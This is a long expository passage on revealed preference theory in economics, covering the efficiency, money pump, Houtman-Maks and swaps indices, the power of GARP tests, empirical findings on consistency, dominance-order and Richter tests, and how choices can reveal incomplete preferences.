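On the reading that Polisson and Quah (2024) give in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, an index of 0.8 means that under some well-behaved score this shopper never overspends by materially more than 20% in a week, and that under every such score she overspends by at least 20%, or very nearly that, in at least one week. Many papers say, less carefully, that she wastes 20% of her money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal she could have reached for less money, and no score fits her choices.

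One score that does this for the bread and tea is min(a + 2b − 4, 2a + b − 4). Both her bundles score 0, and in either week she could have reached 0 by spending 4 on the other bundle, so by this score she overspends by a fifth both times. Under other scores, her purchase in week one is perfect and she overspends by just over a fifth in week two, which is about half as much in total. The index is 0.8 either way because it depends only on the worst week under the most favourable score. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and their definition is precise. Echenique accepts their wording, but his complaint that "wasting 20% of income" means something else still seems right.

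The money pump index instead measures what a trader could make from the inconsistency. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine an arbitrageur who buys each bundle when it is cheap and sells it to the shopper when she is willing to pay more. He gets (1, 2) for 4 at week-two prices and sells it to her for 5 at week-one prices, then does the reverse with (2, 1). He makes 2, and she spends 10, so the index is 0.2. For a cycle of n purchases, in which the last is followed by the first, it is

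Σ pᵏ·(xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) ÷ Σ pᵏ·xᵏ.

The trader is imaginary, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether real traders exploit people this way. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) later proved in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* that the amount of money an arbitrageur can extract from a consumer also measures how far the consumer falls short of maximising a utility function.

In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed finding the smallest number of observations the observer must drop for a score to fit the rest. In the bread and tea example, she needs to drop only one of the two purchases, because a single purchase can't contradict itself. Some economists report the share of observations dropped and others report the share kept, both of which are one half here.

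### When the indices disagree

The indices can differ a good deal, even for two purchases of two goods.

| Purchases | Efficiency index | Money pump index | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) at prices (1, 2); (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 of 2 |
| (4, 8) at prices (½, 1); (10, 0) at prices (1, ½) | 0.8 | 0.35 | 1 of 2 |
| (0, 2) at prices (1, 1); (2, 0) at prices (9, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 of 2 |
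| The three kilos of fruit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 of 3 |

The second row is an example of Echenique's, scaled up by ten. The shopper spends 10 each time. At the first prices, the bundle bought second would have cost 5. At the second prices, the bundle bought first would have cost 8. Breaking one link breaks the cycle, so the efficiency index depends only on the link that is easier to break, the one where the other bundle cost 8. The money pump index adds the two savings, 5 and 2, and divides by the total spending of 20.

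The third row is an extreme case. At prices (1, 1) the two bundles cost the same, so any e below 1 removes that comparison and breaks the cycle. The efficiency index is therefore 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper, even though she later pays 18 for one bundle when the one she chose before costs 2. Echenique and colleagues construct a three-purchase cycle in which the efficiency index is also 1 but the money pump index is arbitrarily close to 1. An observer should therefore report both the index and whether GARP holds.

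The indices can disagree in a different way over longer records. Echenique describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each make ten purchases and whose tastes switch between spending 90% of their money on the second good and spending 90% on the first. Alice switches only for her tenth purchase, whereas Bob switches every time. Both have an efficiency index of 0.8, and in each pair of contradictory purchases a trader could extract 30% of what either shopper spends. They differ on the Houtman-Maks index, because the observer needs to drop only one of Alice's purchases to remove the contradictions, but five of Bob's. Alice has five contradictory pairs and Bob has 25. The Houtman-Maks index is clearly better here for an observer who wants to know how often a shopper departs from a stable ranking.

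That index has the opposite weakness, because the observer drops one purchase whether the shopper overpaid by a penny or by half her budget. But it doesn't need prices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for people who have a favourite point and like options less the further they are from it. More is not always better for them, so there is no obvious point towards which to shrink each budget.

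The measures also differ in how hard they are to compute. A shopper may have a huge number of cycles, each with its own money pump index, and Echenique and colleagues suggested reporting the mean or median. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues showed in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* that both are computationally hard, which makes them impractical for large sets of purchases. They proposed reporting the largest and smallest values instead, which a computer can find quickly. Economists use the efficiency index so much in large part because it is easy to compute.

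### Counting swaps

Suppose someone chooses fruit a hundred times. She is offered each of the three possible pairs 33 times and always chooses as if she ranked cherries above bananas and bananas above apples. The remaining time, she is offered all three fruits and takes an apple. An observer has to drop one of the hundred choices to make the rest fit a ranking, and would also have to drop one if she had taken a banana. But taking the apple looks like the bigger mistake, because it was the lowest-ranked fruit available.

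Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose an index that reflects this difference. For a given ranking, the observer counts how many options on the menu rank above the one the agent chose. These are the options that she would have to swap with the chosen one to make the choice fit. She weights each count by how often the choice occurs, adds up the results, and looks for the ranking with the lowest total:

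swaps index = min over rankings P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A ranked above a by P),

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the agent chooses a from menu A. For the apple, the best ranking is still cherries, bananas, apples, and the index is 2/100. For the banana it would be 1/100. Any other ranking would conflict with at least 33 of the choices.

The index comes with a ranking, so it gives the observer a candidate for the agent's goal even when the choices fail the test. Apesteguia and Ballester show that the ranking uses evidence that other methods ignore. Suppose that in 100 choices, an agent takes cherries over bananas 49 times, bananas over apples 49 times, a banana from all three once, and an apple over cherries once. The ranking with the fewest swaps is again cherries, bananas, apples, with an index of 0.02. A rule proposed by Bernheim and Rangel puts one option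 above another if the agent never chooses the second when the first is available. It puts apples above cherries, because the agent did not take cherries either time apples were also available. The swaps ranking seems more sensible, at least if the two odd choices were mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers the agent's true ranking for a wide class of models of error-prone choice.

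Counting swaps assumes that each step down the ranking matters equally, which an ordinal score cannot justify because it gives only the order of the options. It also assumes a finite menu, but a budget for bread and tea contains infinitely many bundles. Lu and Netzer, in *The swaps index for consumer choice*, extend the index to such budgets and show that it can still recover the true ranking under a further condition.

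### Whether the agent could have failed

The two purchases that passed the test at the start, (3, 3) and (4, 1), could hardly have failed it. In week one, the shopper could have afforded every bundle that she could afford in week two, when tea was more expensive. The two budget lines meet only at six loaves and no tea. Unless she had bought exactly that in week one, she could not have afforded her week-one bundle in week two, so no cycle could have arisen. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that she maximises anything.

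If a shopper spends the whole of each budget, purchases on budgets that never cross cannot contradict each other. Budgets do not cross when her income rises while prices stay the same. Echenique and colleagues point out that, for this reason, large changes in spending relative to changes in prices reduce the test's power, which is its ability to detect contradictory choices.

In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the test's power by simulating consumers who choose at random from the same budgets. The observer can calculate the result by hand for the bread and tea choices that failed. If a random shopper has 5 to spend, she picks the share that goes on bread, with every share equally likely. Her bundle at prices (1, 2) is affordable at prices (2, 1) only if she spends at most a third of her money on bread, and her bundle at prices (2, 1) is affordable at prices (1, 2) only if she spends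 at most a third on tea. She contradicts herself when both happen, which has a probability of 1/9. Eight random shoppers in nine would therefore pass, so passing would again show little, and failing is more informative. If each shopper instead shopped for ten weeks at each pair of prices, only about three in a hundred would pass.

Comparison with random choosers also helps in judging whether an agent's efficiency index is high or low. An index of 0.8 is poor on budgets where random choosers average 0.95 and good where they average 0.6. Any threshold set without such a comparison is arbitrary. Hal Varian, who developed much of the modern test, suggested a threshold of 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons".

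Random choosers are still an incomplete check, because the agent may be inconsistent in a particular way. Echenique gives an example with three goods and an income of 1, in which a shopper spends 98% of her money on the second good the first time and 98% on the third good the next time. If the prices are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (1, 0.1, 1), her efficiency index is about 0.2. If they are (1, 1, 0.1) and then (0.1, 1, 1), she passes. Each pair of prices is the other with the goods relabelled, so random choosers do equally well on both. Only someone who suspected that her taste for those two goods was unstable would know to use the first pair. An index measured on one set of budgets is therefore hard to compare with an index measured on another, even for the same person.

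### How consistent people are

Echenique and colleagues applied the test to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a city in the American Midwest, recorded by checkout scanners between June 1991 and June 1993. Of these households, 396 (about 80%) violated GARP at least once. The violations were mostly small, with the money pump index centred on about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month.

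Echenique and colleagues then asked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain even that. For two purchases that contradict each other, the trader's profit is (p¹ − p²)·(x¹ − x²). If the household maximises a score at the true prices, and an extra dollar is worth the same to it on both occasions, Afriat's inequalities imply that this quantity cannot be positive at the true prices. Any profit must then come from errors in the prices, and the observer can calculate how large a profit such errors would plausibly produce. Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational, but they acknowledge that their test rejects too seldom, which weakens this result. As with the dinner guest, it also matters what counts as a good. They grouped food into fourteen categories, such as cereal and coffee, and grouping different products together can create violations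 that were not in the original purchases.

In experiments, the researcher sets the prices and can make sure that the budgets cross. In one of the largest, published in 2014 as *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman gave 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel 25 budgets each. On each budget, a participant divided tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one of them, picked at random, would pay out. The two goods were money paid if the first account was picked and money paid if the second was picked. The efficiency index averaged 0.881. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth.

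Inconsistent choices may help explain this link, since they ought to cost people money outside the laboratory as well. The link could also arise because some people are more careful or more comfortable with graphs, and these people may become wealthier for other reasons. Echenique and colleagues found a similar pattern in the grocery data, where poorer, older and less educated households had more severe violations.

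Perfect consistency is rare when the test is demanding. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, reanalysed an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 choices, although the average efficiency index was 0.870. Aguiar and Kashaev also tested whether GARP helps predict the choices of this group, most of whom violated it. They further trained a general-purpose forecasting program on simulated shoppers who all satisfied GARP, then had it forecast each person's remaining 15 choices from the first 35. Its error was 31% lower than the original program's for the next choice, and 17% to 18% lower over the next five to fifteen. Part of the gain may come from learning how prices limit what people can buy, which applies even to someone choosing at random. Still, the result suggests that treating these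 people as nearly consistent is a useful approximation.

It is more doubtful that the index measures a lasting trait of a person. Aguiar and Kashaev cite 2022 work by Nitsch and colleagues, who found that the efficiency index and similar measures are highly sensitive to how the researcher designs the measurement. In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared the same people's supermarket purchases with their choices in experiments, and found no correlation between their consistency when shopping and their consistency when choosing among risky prospects. So someone with an index of 0.95 in one experiment may be no more consistent than average at the supermarket. Averages for large groups are more reliable because errors in individual scores tend to cancel out, but they still depend on the budgets the researcher chose.

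## Testing choices where there are no goods or prices

A score that rates every option equally fits any record of choices. For a shopper, the assumption that more of every good is better rules out this score, because it implies that she strictly prefers the bundle she bought to any that would have cost less. When the options are gambles, delivery routes or political positions, there are usually no prices from which to infer strict preferences this way. The observer can instead fix some comparisons in advance that any acceptable score must respect, or assume that the agent strictly prefers what it picks to every available option it didn't pick.

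### A dominance order in place of "more is better"

Nishimura and colleagues show how to test choices against comparisons fixed in advance. They start with a choice environment, which consists of a set X of options, a dominance order ⊵ on X, and the menus from which the observer sees the agent choose. They interpret x ⊵ y to mean that everyone agrees x is at least as good as y. If x ⊵ y holds but y ⊵ x does not, then x strictly dominates y, written x ▷ y. The order must be transitive and rank every option at least as good as itself, but it can leave most pairs unranked.

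A score u respects the order if u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever x ⊵ y, and u(x) > u(y) whenever x ▷ y. If the order contains even one strict comparison, a score that gives every option the same value does not respect it.

The order also lets the observer compare options that never appear on the same menu. If the agent picks x when z is available, and z ⊵ y, then any acceptable score must satisfy u(x) ≥ u(z) ≥ u(y). The relation x R y means that the menu from which the agent picked x contains y or something that dominates y, and x P y means that this menu contains something that strictly dominates y. Generalised cyclical consistency forbids any sequence of chosen options x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ with xᴷ P x¹. The sequence can consist of a single option, so the agent violates the condition if it picks something that another option on the same menu strictly dominates.

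The name comes from *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2013), an earlier paper by the same economists. If the options are bundles of goods, the menus are budgets and the order is "more of every good is better", the condition is the same as GARP. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) defines a weaker version that rules out only conflicts between two choices, so choices that form a longer cycle can still satisfy it.

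### Two choices among four lotteries

Suppose an agent chooses among lotteries that pay $0, $10 or $20. For lotteries over money, the usual dominance order is first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every amount, its chance of paying that amount or more is at least as high as the other's. The dominance is strict if, for some amount, the first lottery's chance is higher.

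| Lottery | Chance of $0 | Chance of $10 | Chance of $20 | Chance of at least $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **a′** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **b** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **b′** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The last two columns show that a′ strictly dominates a and that b′ strictly dominates b. No other pair is ranked. For example, b′ is more likely than a to pay at least $10 but less likely to pay $20.

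The agent picks a from the menu {a, b′} and b from the menu {b, a′}. Each choice makes sense by itself. Someone who wants the best chance of $20 would take a over b′, and someone who mainly wants to avoid getting nothing would take b over a′. No option appears on both menus, so the choices do not conflict directly. Without a dominance order, the observer could score a and b at 1 and a′ and b′ at 0. But this would rank a 50% chance of $20 above a 60% chance.

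Nishimura and colleagues give a four-step test:

1. Check that nothing on a menu strictly dominates the agent's pick from it. Neither a and b′ nor b and a′ are ranked, so both choices pass.
2. List every R between chosen options. The agent picked a when b′ was available, and b′ dominates b, so a R b. It picked b when a′ was available, and a′ dominates a, so b R a.
3. Find the cycles. Here a R b and b R a form one.
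4. Check whether every comparison in each cycle is a tie. Here b′ strictly dominates b, so a P b, and the choices fail.

An acceptable score would have to satisfy u(a) ≥ u(b′) > u(b) ≥ u(a′) > u(a), which is impossible.

The agent could have made four different pairs of choices from the two menus, and only this pair fails the test. An agent that tossed a coin each time would therefore pass three times in four, so passing on two menus like these is weak evidence of a goal. The work stays manageable with more menus, because for m chosen options the observer has at most m(m − 1) comparisons to check in the second step, and she can find the cycles by closing chains as she did for GARP. Nishimura and colleagues expect the test to be easy in many applications, though this depends on how hard it is to tell whether anything on a menu dominates a given option.

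The observer can still grade the failure with the Houtman-Maks index. Here she would have to drop one of the two choices.

### Completing the ranking

Any agent that maximises an acceptable score passes this test. Nishimura and colleagues prove the converse for rankings. If the choices satisfy generalised cyclical consistency, then some complete and transitive ranking rationalises them and respects the dominance order. The theorem holds for any kind of option and any number of menus.

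Suppose the agent had instead picked b′ from {a, b′} and a′ from {b, a′}. These choices rank b′ at least as high as a, and a′ at least as high as b. The dominance order ranks a′ above a and b′ above b. None of this ranks a′ against b′ or a against b, so the observer can complete the ranking as a′, b′, a, b, with scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, or as b′, a′, b, a.

The general proof works the same way for any set of options. It starts with the comparisons given by the choices and the dominance order, then adds every comparison that follows from a chain of these. The result is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any such ranking can be extended to cover every pair without losing a strict comparison. The extended ranking rationalises the choices because it places each chosen option at least as high as everything else on its menu.

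It remains to show that the completed ranking respects the dominance order. Suppose x ▷ y. The partial ranking then puts x at least as high as y. If a chain also put y at least as high as x, the choices would violate generalised cyclical consistency. The partial ranking therefore puts x strictly above y, and so does its completion.

If there are finitely many options, the observer can turn the completed ranking into a score by numbering its levels. A complete ranking of infinitely many options may have no score, as with Helen's ranking of cars in the opening section. Nishimura and colleagues prove a second theorem for options such as lotteries over a fixed list of prizes. If the observer has finitely many menus, and the menus and the dominance order satisfy certain continuity conditions, passing the same test guarantees that a continuous score exists. Continuity also matters for prediction,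 because without it an infinite menu might have no best option to predict.

### What is lost without prices

Afriat's theorem gave the observer a formula that could score any bundle of bread and tea from only two purchases. Szpilrajn's theorem shows that a completed ranking exists but gives no such formula, and for infinite sets its proof relies on a form of the axiom of choice. The observer can still complete a short list by hand, as with the four lotteries, but to score every possible lottery she needs another method.

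She also loses the guarantee that a concave score fits. Concavity is about mixtures of options, and many kinds of options can't be mixed. Even for bread and tea, the ranking that Nishimura and colleagues construct can conflict with concavity. Suppose bread and tea both cost 1, and a shopper with 6 to spend buys six loaves one week and six packets of tea the next. A concave score that fits these choices must rate three of each at least as highly as the bundles the shopper bought. Nishimura and colleagues' ranking makes only those two bundles best on this budget, because nothing in the purchases requires three of each to be equally good.

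Doing without concavity is not always a disadvantage. If the two goods are payments in different states of the world, assuming a concave score rules out the preferences of some people who like risk. Nishimura and colleagues point out that an observer who assumes concavity can draw false conclusions about such a person, even if a concave score fits their purchases.

### Richter's route

Richter's *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966) gives a test that needs no dominance order. It assumes that the agent's recorded picks from a menu are all of its best options there, so every option it doesn't pick is strictly worse. Blume and Easley's definition in the opening section used the same assumption to exclude the score that rates all options equally.

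Richter's condition is the congruence axiom. Suppose a chain of choices ranks x at least as high as y. If the agent picks y from a menu that contains x, it must also pick x from that menu. This must hold if the agent's picks are exactly the best options under some ranking, because x is at least as good as y and y is among the best, so x is too. Richter proved the converse, that whenever the condition holds, some complete and transitive ranking has exactly the agent's picks as the best options on every menu.

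The weak axiom led to a similar conclusion in the opening section, but only on the assumption that every pair and every triple of options occurs as a menu. Richter's theorem works for any collection of menus because his axiom covers chains of every length, so it can detect the fruit cycle from pairs alone. If the shopper takes cherries over bananas and bananas over apples, those two choices form a chain that ranks cherries at least as high as apples. She violates the axiom if she then takes an apple and leaves the cherries.

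The agent with the four lotteries passes Richter's test, because its two menus have no option in common. It fails only when the observer adds the dominance order. The fruit shopper would pass the dominance test if the observer had no reason to rank one fruit above another, because all three could have the same score.

### When each test is justified

Nishimura and colleagues (2013) explain that Richter assumes the observer sees every choice the agent finds acceptable, whereas Afriat assumes she may see only one per menu. This difference matters when the agent is indifferent between options. Suppose a guest who likes coffee and tea equally takes coffee when offered coffee or tea, but takes tea when offered coffee, tea or water. If the observer treats each pick as his only acceptable one, his choices violate the congruence axiom, even though a ranking with coffee and tea tied explains both.

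She could avoid this mistake by offering him each menu many times and recording everything he picks. Richter's test is reasonable if she has done this or has another reason to rule out ties. If she has one pick per menu and cannot rule out ties, the dominance test is safer, provided she can defend the order. If both assumptions are justified, she can combine them by using a version of Richter's theorem that Nishimura and colleagues prove, in which the ranking must also respect a dominance order. This version would reject both the fruit shopper and the agent with the lotteries.

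Sometimes no dominance order is plausible. A politician may have a favourite level of spending on schools and another on roads, and may dislike going above either as much as going below it. Knowing only this, the observer cannot rank any two policies in advance. Nishimura and colleagues note that any choices then pass a test that allows ties, though Richter's test remains available. If the observer suspects that the politician always sides with a particular group, she can use the group's known preferences as the dominance order. For instance, she might count one policy as better than another only if every member of the group prefers it. The test then checks whether the politician's choices fit any ranking that never goes against the group's unanimous view.

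### Where a dominance order comes from

First-order stochastic dominance can be useful even when there are prices. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a person with 2 to spend on payments from two accounts, only one of which will pay out, with equal chances for each. A payment of 1 costs 2 in the first account and 1 in the second, and the person buys a payment of 1 in the first. A single purchase like this cannot violate GARP. But the same money would have bought a payment of 2 in the second account, with the same chance of paying out, so no score that respects first-order stochastic dominance can fit the purchase.

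Economists have applied this stricter test to experiments in which people divide money between such accounts. In *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) used Afriat's efficiency index to measure how far people's choices depart from maximising a score that respects the order, and from more specific theories of choice under risk.

An observer can also choose a stronger order. Second-order stochastic dominance ranks every pair of lotteries that first-order dominance ranks, and also counts reducing risk as an improvement when the average payoff stays the same. Lotteries a and b both pay $10 on average, but b has smaller chances of the two extreme outcomes, so it now dominates a. Since b′ dominates b, it also dominates a. The agent that picked a from {a, b′} therefore fails on that first choice alone. This test is more demanding, but the agent may fail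 it just because it likes to gamble.

For payments over time, the order can come from impatience, meaning that moving larger payments earlier never makes the agent worse off. For example, 10 now and 5 later is at least as good as 5 now and 10 later. Nishimura and colleagues build the order for longer streams from such swaps, so (4, 3, 6, 5) improves on (4, 3, 5, 6) because the 6 arrives earlier. The observer can then test for impatience without assuming a discount rate or a particular discounting formula. The agent's choices must be binding, because otherwise a change of mind could look like a preference about timing.

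An observer can also use an order over options to test whether an agent ignores something. Suppose she treats two payment streams as equally good whenever they contain the same payments in a different sequence, and counts larger payments as better. No score that respects this order can depend on timing. If the agent's choices fail the test, they do not fit any score that increases with the size of the payments and does not depend on when they arrive.

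The observer can define a similar order for an agent that uses resources. Suppose a delivery robot chooses among routes. The observer might say that one route dominates another if it delivers the same parcels using no more time and no more battery power, and less of at least one. This order doesn't rank a fast route that drains the battery against a slow route that saves power, so the robot can make that trade-off in any consistent way. But the robot fails the test if it takes a route that uses 30% of its battery when another would have delivered the same parcels just as quickly using 20%.

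### When the agent does not share the order

The robot's score may not depend on battery power, perhaps because the robot recharges at every stop. It could then maximise a consistent score and still fail the test. The test therefore assumes that the dominance order matches the agent's preferences, as well as that the observer has described the options correctly and that the agent maximises something. If the choices fail, any of these assumptions could be wrong.

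A mistaken order can also mislead the observer when the agent passes the test. Suppose the robot has only chosen between fast routes that drain the battery and slow routes that save it, and has always taken the fast one. These choices fit the observer's order, so any score she attributes to the robot will rank the route that uses less power higher when two routes are equally fast. But this ranking comes entirely from her assumption. If the robot does not care about power, the score will predict choices the robot has no reason to make.

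She can respond to this problem by keeping only the comparisons she is confident about. For the robot, she might keep the comparison on time but apply it only to routes that use the same amount of power. She must then leave routes that use different amounts of power unranked rather than treat them as equally good, which would assume that the robot is indifferent to power. Each comparison she drops can reduce the number of choices she can reject. Allowing indifference wherever the order has a strict comparison would not solve the problem, because the score that ties every option would be acceptable again.

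The observer can check the order directly by offering a menu that makes the comparison easy, such as {a, a′}. If the agent takes a, it either does not want more money or has made a mistake, and repeating the menu helps to tell which. If it takes a′ every time but still fails on more complicated menus, it probably shares the order and sometimes fails to apply it.

People seem to violate orders that economists consider obvious. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested every axiom behind expected utility theory on individual subjects. For the vast majority, departures from having a complete and transitive ranking, from respecting dominance, or from both were large compared with departures from independence, the axiom economists have mostly blamed for the theory's failures. Independence goes beyond having a ranking that respects dominance. Confusion or carelessness seems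 a more likely cause of most dominance violations than a wish for less money, though a violation alone does not reveal its cause. The violation rate may also depend on how the experimenter presents the choices. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, worked out which choices from a budget line violate the order and used the result to compare violation rates across several kinds of experimental task.

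### Which theories of choice have a test

GARP, generalised cyclical consistency and the congruence axiom each turn a claim about an unobserved ranking into a condition on observed choices. In *General revealed preference theory*, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) ask when such a condition exists. To be a useful test, the condition must be universal, meaning that it consists of statements about all options, such as "no chain of choices forms a strict cycle". It must also be effective, meaning that an algorithm will detect any violation after finitely many steps.

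Their theorem applies to any theory that an observer could state fully in universal axioms that an algorithm can list, if she could see the agent's ranking as well as its choices. Any such theory also has a universal and effective test that uses the choices alone. Preference maximisation meets this condition because its axioms are all statements about every pair or triple of options: the ranking compares every pair, is transitive, and agrees with each weak or strict preference the agent reveals. Requiring the ranking to respect a dominance order only adds more statements of this kind, so the theorem also covers the approach of Nishimura and colleagues.

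The proof that a universal test exists relies on the compactness theorem from logic. Roughly, if the observer can find a suitable ranking for every finite set of options, she can find one for all the options together. The proof guarantees that an algorithm exists but doesn't limit how long it takes to run, whereas the four-step test is a specific procedure that researchers can use.

Some theories do not meet the condition. Chambers and colleagues give the example of a theory that every man in an infinite universe can be matched with exactly one woman. Even if the observer could see the matching, the theory would still assert that a partner exists for each man, which is not a universal statement. The theory would be false if there were infinitely many men and a larger infinity of women, but no finite set of observations could show this.

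A universal theory can still be hard to test. Suppose a scientist claims that no circle of people, each of whom loves only the next, has a size on a certain list. A single circle whose size is on the list would refute the claim. But if no algorithm can produce the list, someone who finds a circle of 50 people may have no way to show that 50 is on it. If an algorithm can produce the list, she can run it, and 50 will eventually appear if it is on the list. If it is not, she might wait forever, so the theorem guarantees that she can demonstrate a violation but not that she can demonstrate a fit.

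Chambers and colleagues also apply their theorem to players in a game, who rank every combination of strategies. If players could be indifferent among all combinations, anything they did would count as a Nash equilibrium, so no observation could refute the theory that they play Nash equilibria. Chambers and colleagues therefore require rankings without ties. Under that requirement, the theory has a universal and effective test.

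The two outcomes of Dasgupta and colleagues' game with columns a, b and c pass such a test, although player 1's choices of columns looked inconsistent. For both outcomes to be equilibria, player 1 has to prefer a to b and c when player 2 plays Bottom, and c to a when player 2 plays Middle. These preferences do not conflict, because they concern different combinations of strategies. The preferences required of player 2 do not conflict either. An observer can therefore attribute to each player a ranking of the combinations.

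## When the agent leaves some options unranked

In both the dominance test and Richter's test, the observer looks for a complete ranking, so she has to rank even the pairs of options that the choices leave open. This does no harm if the agent ranks such a pair and she only lacks the evidence to see how. But the agent may not rank the pair either, and then any complete ranking gives it a preference it does not have.

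Suppose a tenant is choosing between a flat by the sea (A) and a flat near his friends (B), and considers neither at least as good as the other. A- is the flat by the sea with the rent $10 higher. He prefers A to A-, but $10 is too little to settle a choice between the sea and his friends, so he leaves A- and B unranked as well. If he had been indifferent between A and B, the extra $10 would have made him prefer B to A-.

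### Best and maximal options

Amartya Sen distinguishes best options from maximal ones. An option is best if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and maximal if nothing on the menu is strictly better.

| Menu | Best | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| **{A, A-}** | A | A |
| **{A, B}** | none | A and B |
| **{A-, B}** | none | A- and B |
| **{A, A-, B}** | none | A and B |

If the ranking is complete, the best options and the maximal options are the same. If it is incomplete, any two best options are still tied, but two maximal options may be tied or unranked relative to each other, as Suzumura (2006) notes in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*.

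A tenant who accepted only a best option could never choose between A and B. Bradley (2015) considers this requirement too strict in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, because an agent that cannot compare two options should normally be free to take either. So, unless the agent can put off choosing, the rest of this section assumes that it accepts any maximal option.

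### How a gap differs from a tie

Suppose the observer offers each menu many times and records every flat the tenant is willing to take. Her record then matches the last column of the table. No single score ranks exactly these flats highest on every menu. The tenant accepts both flats from {A, B} and both from {A-, B}, so all three would need the same score, yet he never takes A- when A is available.

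The tenant's choices satisfy Sen's condition alpha but violate condition beta. Alpha says that if the agent picks an option from a menu, it also picks that option from any smaller menu that contains it. Beta says that if the agent picks two options from a menu, it picks both or neither when more options are added. The tenant accepts both A- and B from {A-, B}, but once A is added, he accepts only B of those two. If A- and B were tied, anything better than A- would also be better than B.

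A record like this is unusual enough to be informative. These four menus allow 189 possible records of the acceptable options, of which 13 fit a single score and another six fit a ranking with gaps. All six have the same pattern as the tenant's, with one option better than another and the third unranked against both.

Economists have commonly believed that the preferences revealed by choices must be complete. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) challenged this belief. They relaxed the weak axiom, which the tenant violates, and showed that choices can then distinguish indecision from indifference.

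The observer must still rule out intransitive indifference before she can conclude that the ranking has a gap. Suppose another tenant ranks every pair of flats but ignores small differences between unlike ones. He counts A as equal to B and B as equal to A-, but prefers A to A-. He will accept the same flats from every menu as the first tenant, although his ranking has no gaps. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which such patterns reveal incompleteness. They add that the pattern arguably threatens rational choice only if the ranking is complete.

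A record of one pick per menu can mislead the observer, as with the guest who liked coffee and tea equally. If the tenant must name one flat each time, he might choose A- over B one day and B over A the next. If the observer reads these choices as weak preferences, A- ranks at least as high as A, which contradicts the tenant's preference for the lower rent. The agent with the four lotteries in the previous section may have failed its test for the same reason.

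The observer can reduce this problem by letting people choose several options or none. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) used a laboratory experiment to separate strict preference, indifference and indecision. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some subjects could put off choosing. Some of them departed from standard rationality by deferring rather than contradicting themselves. For most of these subjects, a transitive ranking with gaps explained the behaviour better than a complete one. In this model, people choose when the menu has a best option and defer otherwise, so the tenant would take A from {A, A-} but defer when offered A or B.

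An observer who can only watch the agent make one choice at a time has to rely on how often it takes each option. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends Eliaz and Ok's method to choices that vary at random. Mistakes complicate this, because a careless tenant who slightly prefers B to A- will sometimes take A-. He should also sometimes take A- over A, unless that comparison is so easy that he never gets it wrong.

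### A set of scores

The observer can describe the tenant with two scores instead of one:

| | A | A- | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score for someone who values the sea more** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Score for someone who values friends more** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

She predicts that he will reject a flat only if some available flat beats it on both scores. Of the two versions of the flat by the sea, A beats A- on both scores. B beats each version on one score and loses to it on the other. Her predictions match the choices in the earlier table exactly.

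The same method works for the four lotteries. Let one score be the chance of $20 and the other the chance of at least $10. The agent chose a over b′, and a has the higher chance of $20. It chose b over a′, and b has the higher chance of at least $10. In neither case does the rejected lottery beat the chosen one on both scores, and both scores respect the dominance order among the four lotteries.

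When options have uncertain results, an agent may be undecided about its tastes or about the odds. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates these cases. An agent undecided about its tastes has one set of probabilities and several scores, and it prefers one gamble to another when the first has a higher average on every score. An agent undecided about the odds has one score and several sets of probabilities.

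A set of scores can fit an agent's choices too easily. Suppose the fruit shopper's choices form a cycle, and the observer attributes two scores to her, one that gives cherries 3, bananas 2 and apples 1, and another that gives cherries 1, bananas 2 and apples 3. No fruit beats another on both scores, so any choice fits. The flat score has the same problem, and a dominance order helps in the same way. If A must beat A- on every score, then no acceptable set fits a tenant who takes A- when A is available.

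A full record of acceptable options is harder to explain. For example, no set of scores can explain the polite dinner guest's choices if his picks are the only pieces he would accept. He accepts the medium piece only when the large one is there, which violates alpha. Removing the large piece cannot make the small one beat the medium one on every score.

### Suzumura consistency

A ranking with gaps can still be transitive, as the tenant's is. Bradley argues that even transitivity may be too much to require. He imagines a teacher who knows only a range for each student's mark:

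| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| **Bob** | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| **Carol** | 75–85 | 55–65 |

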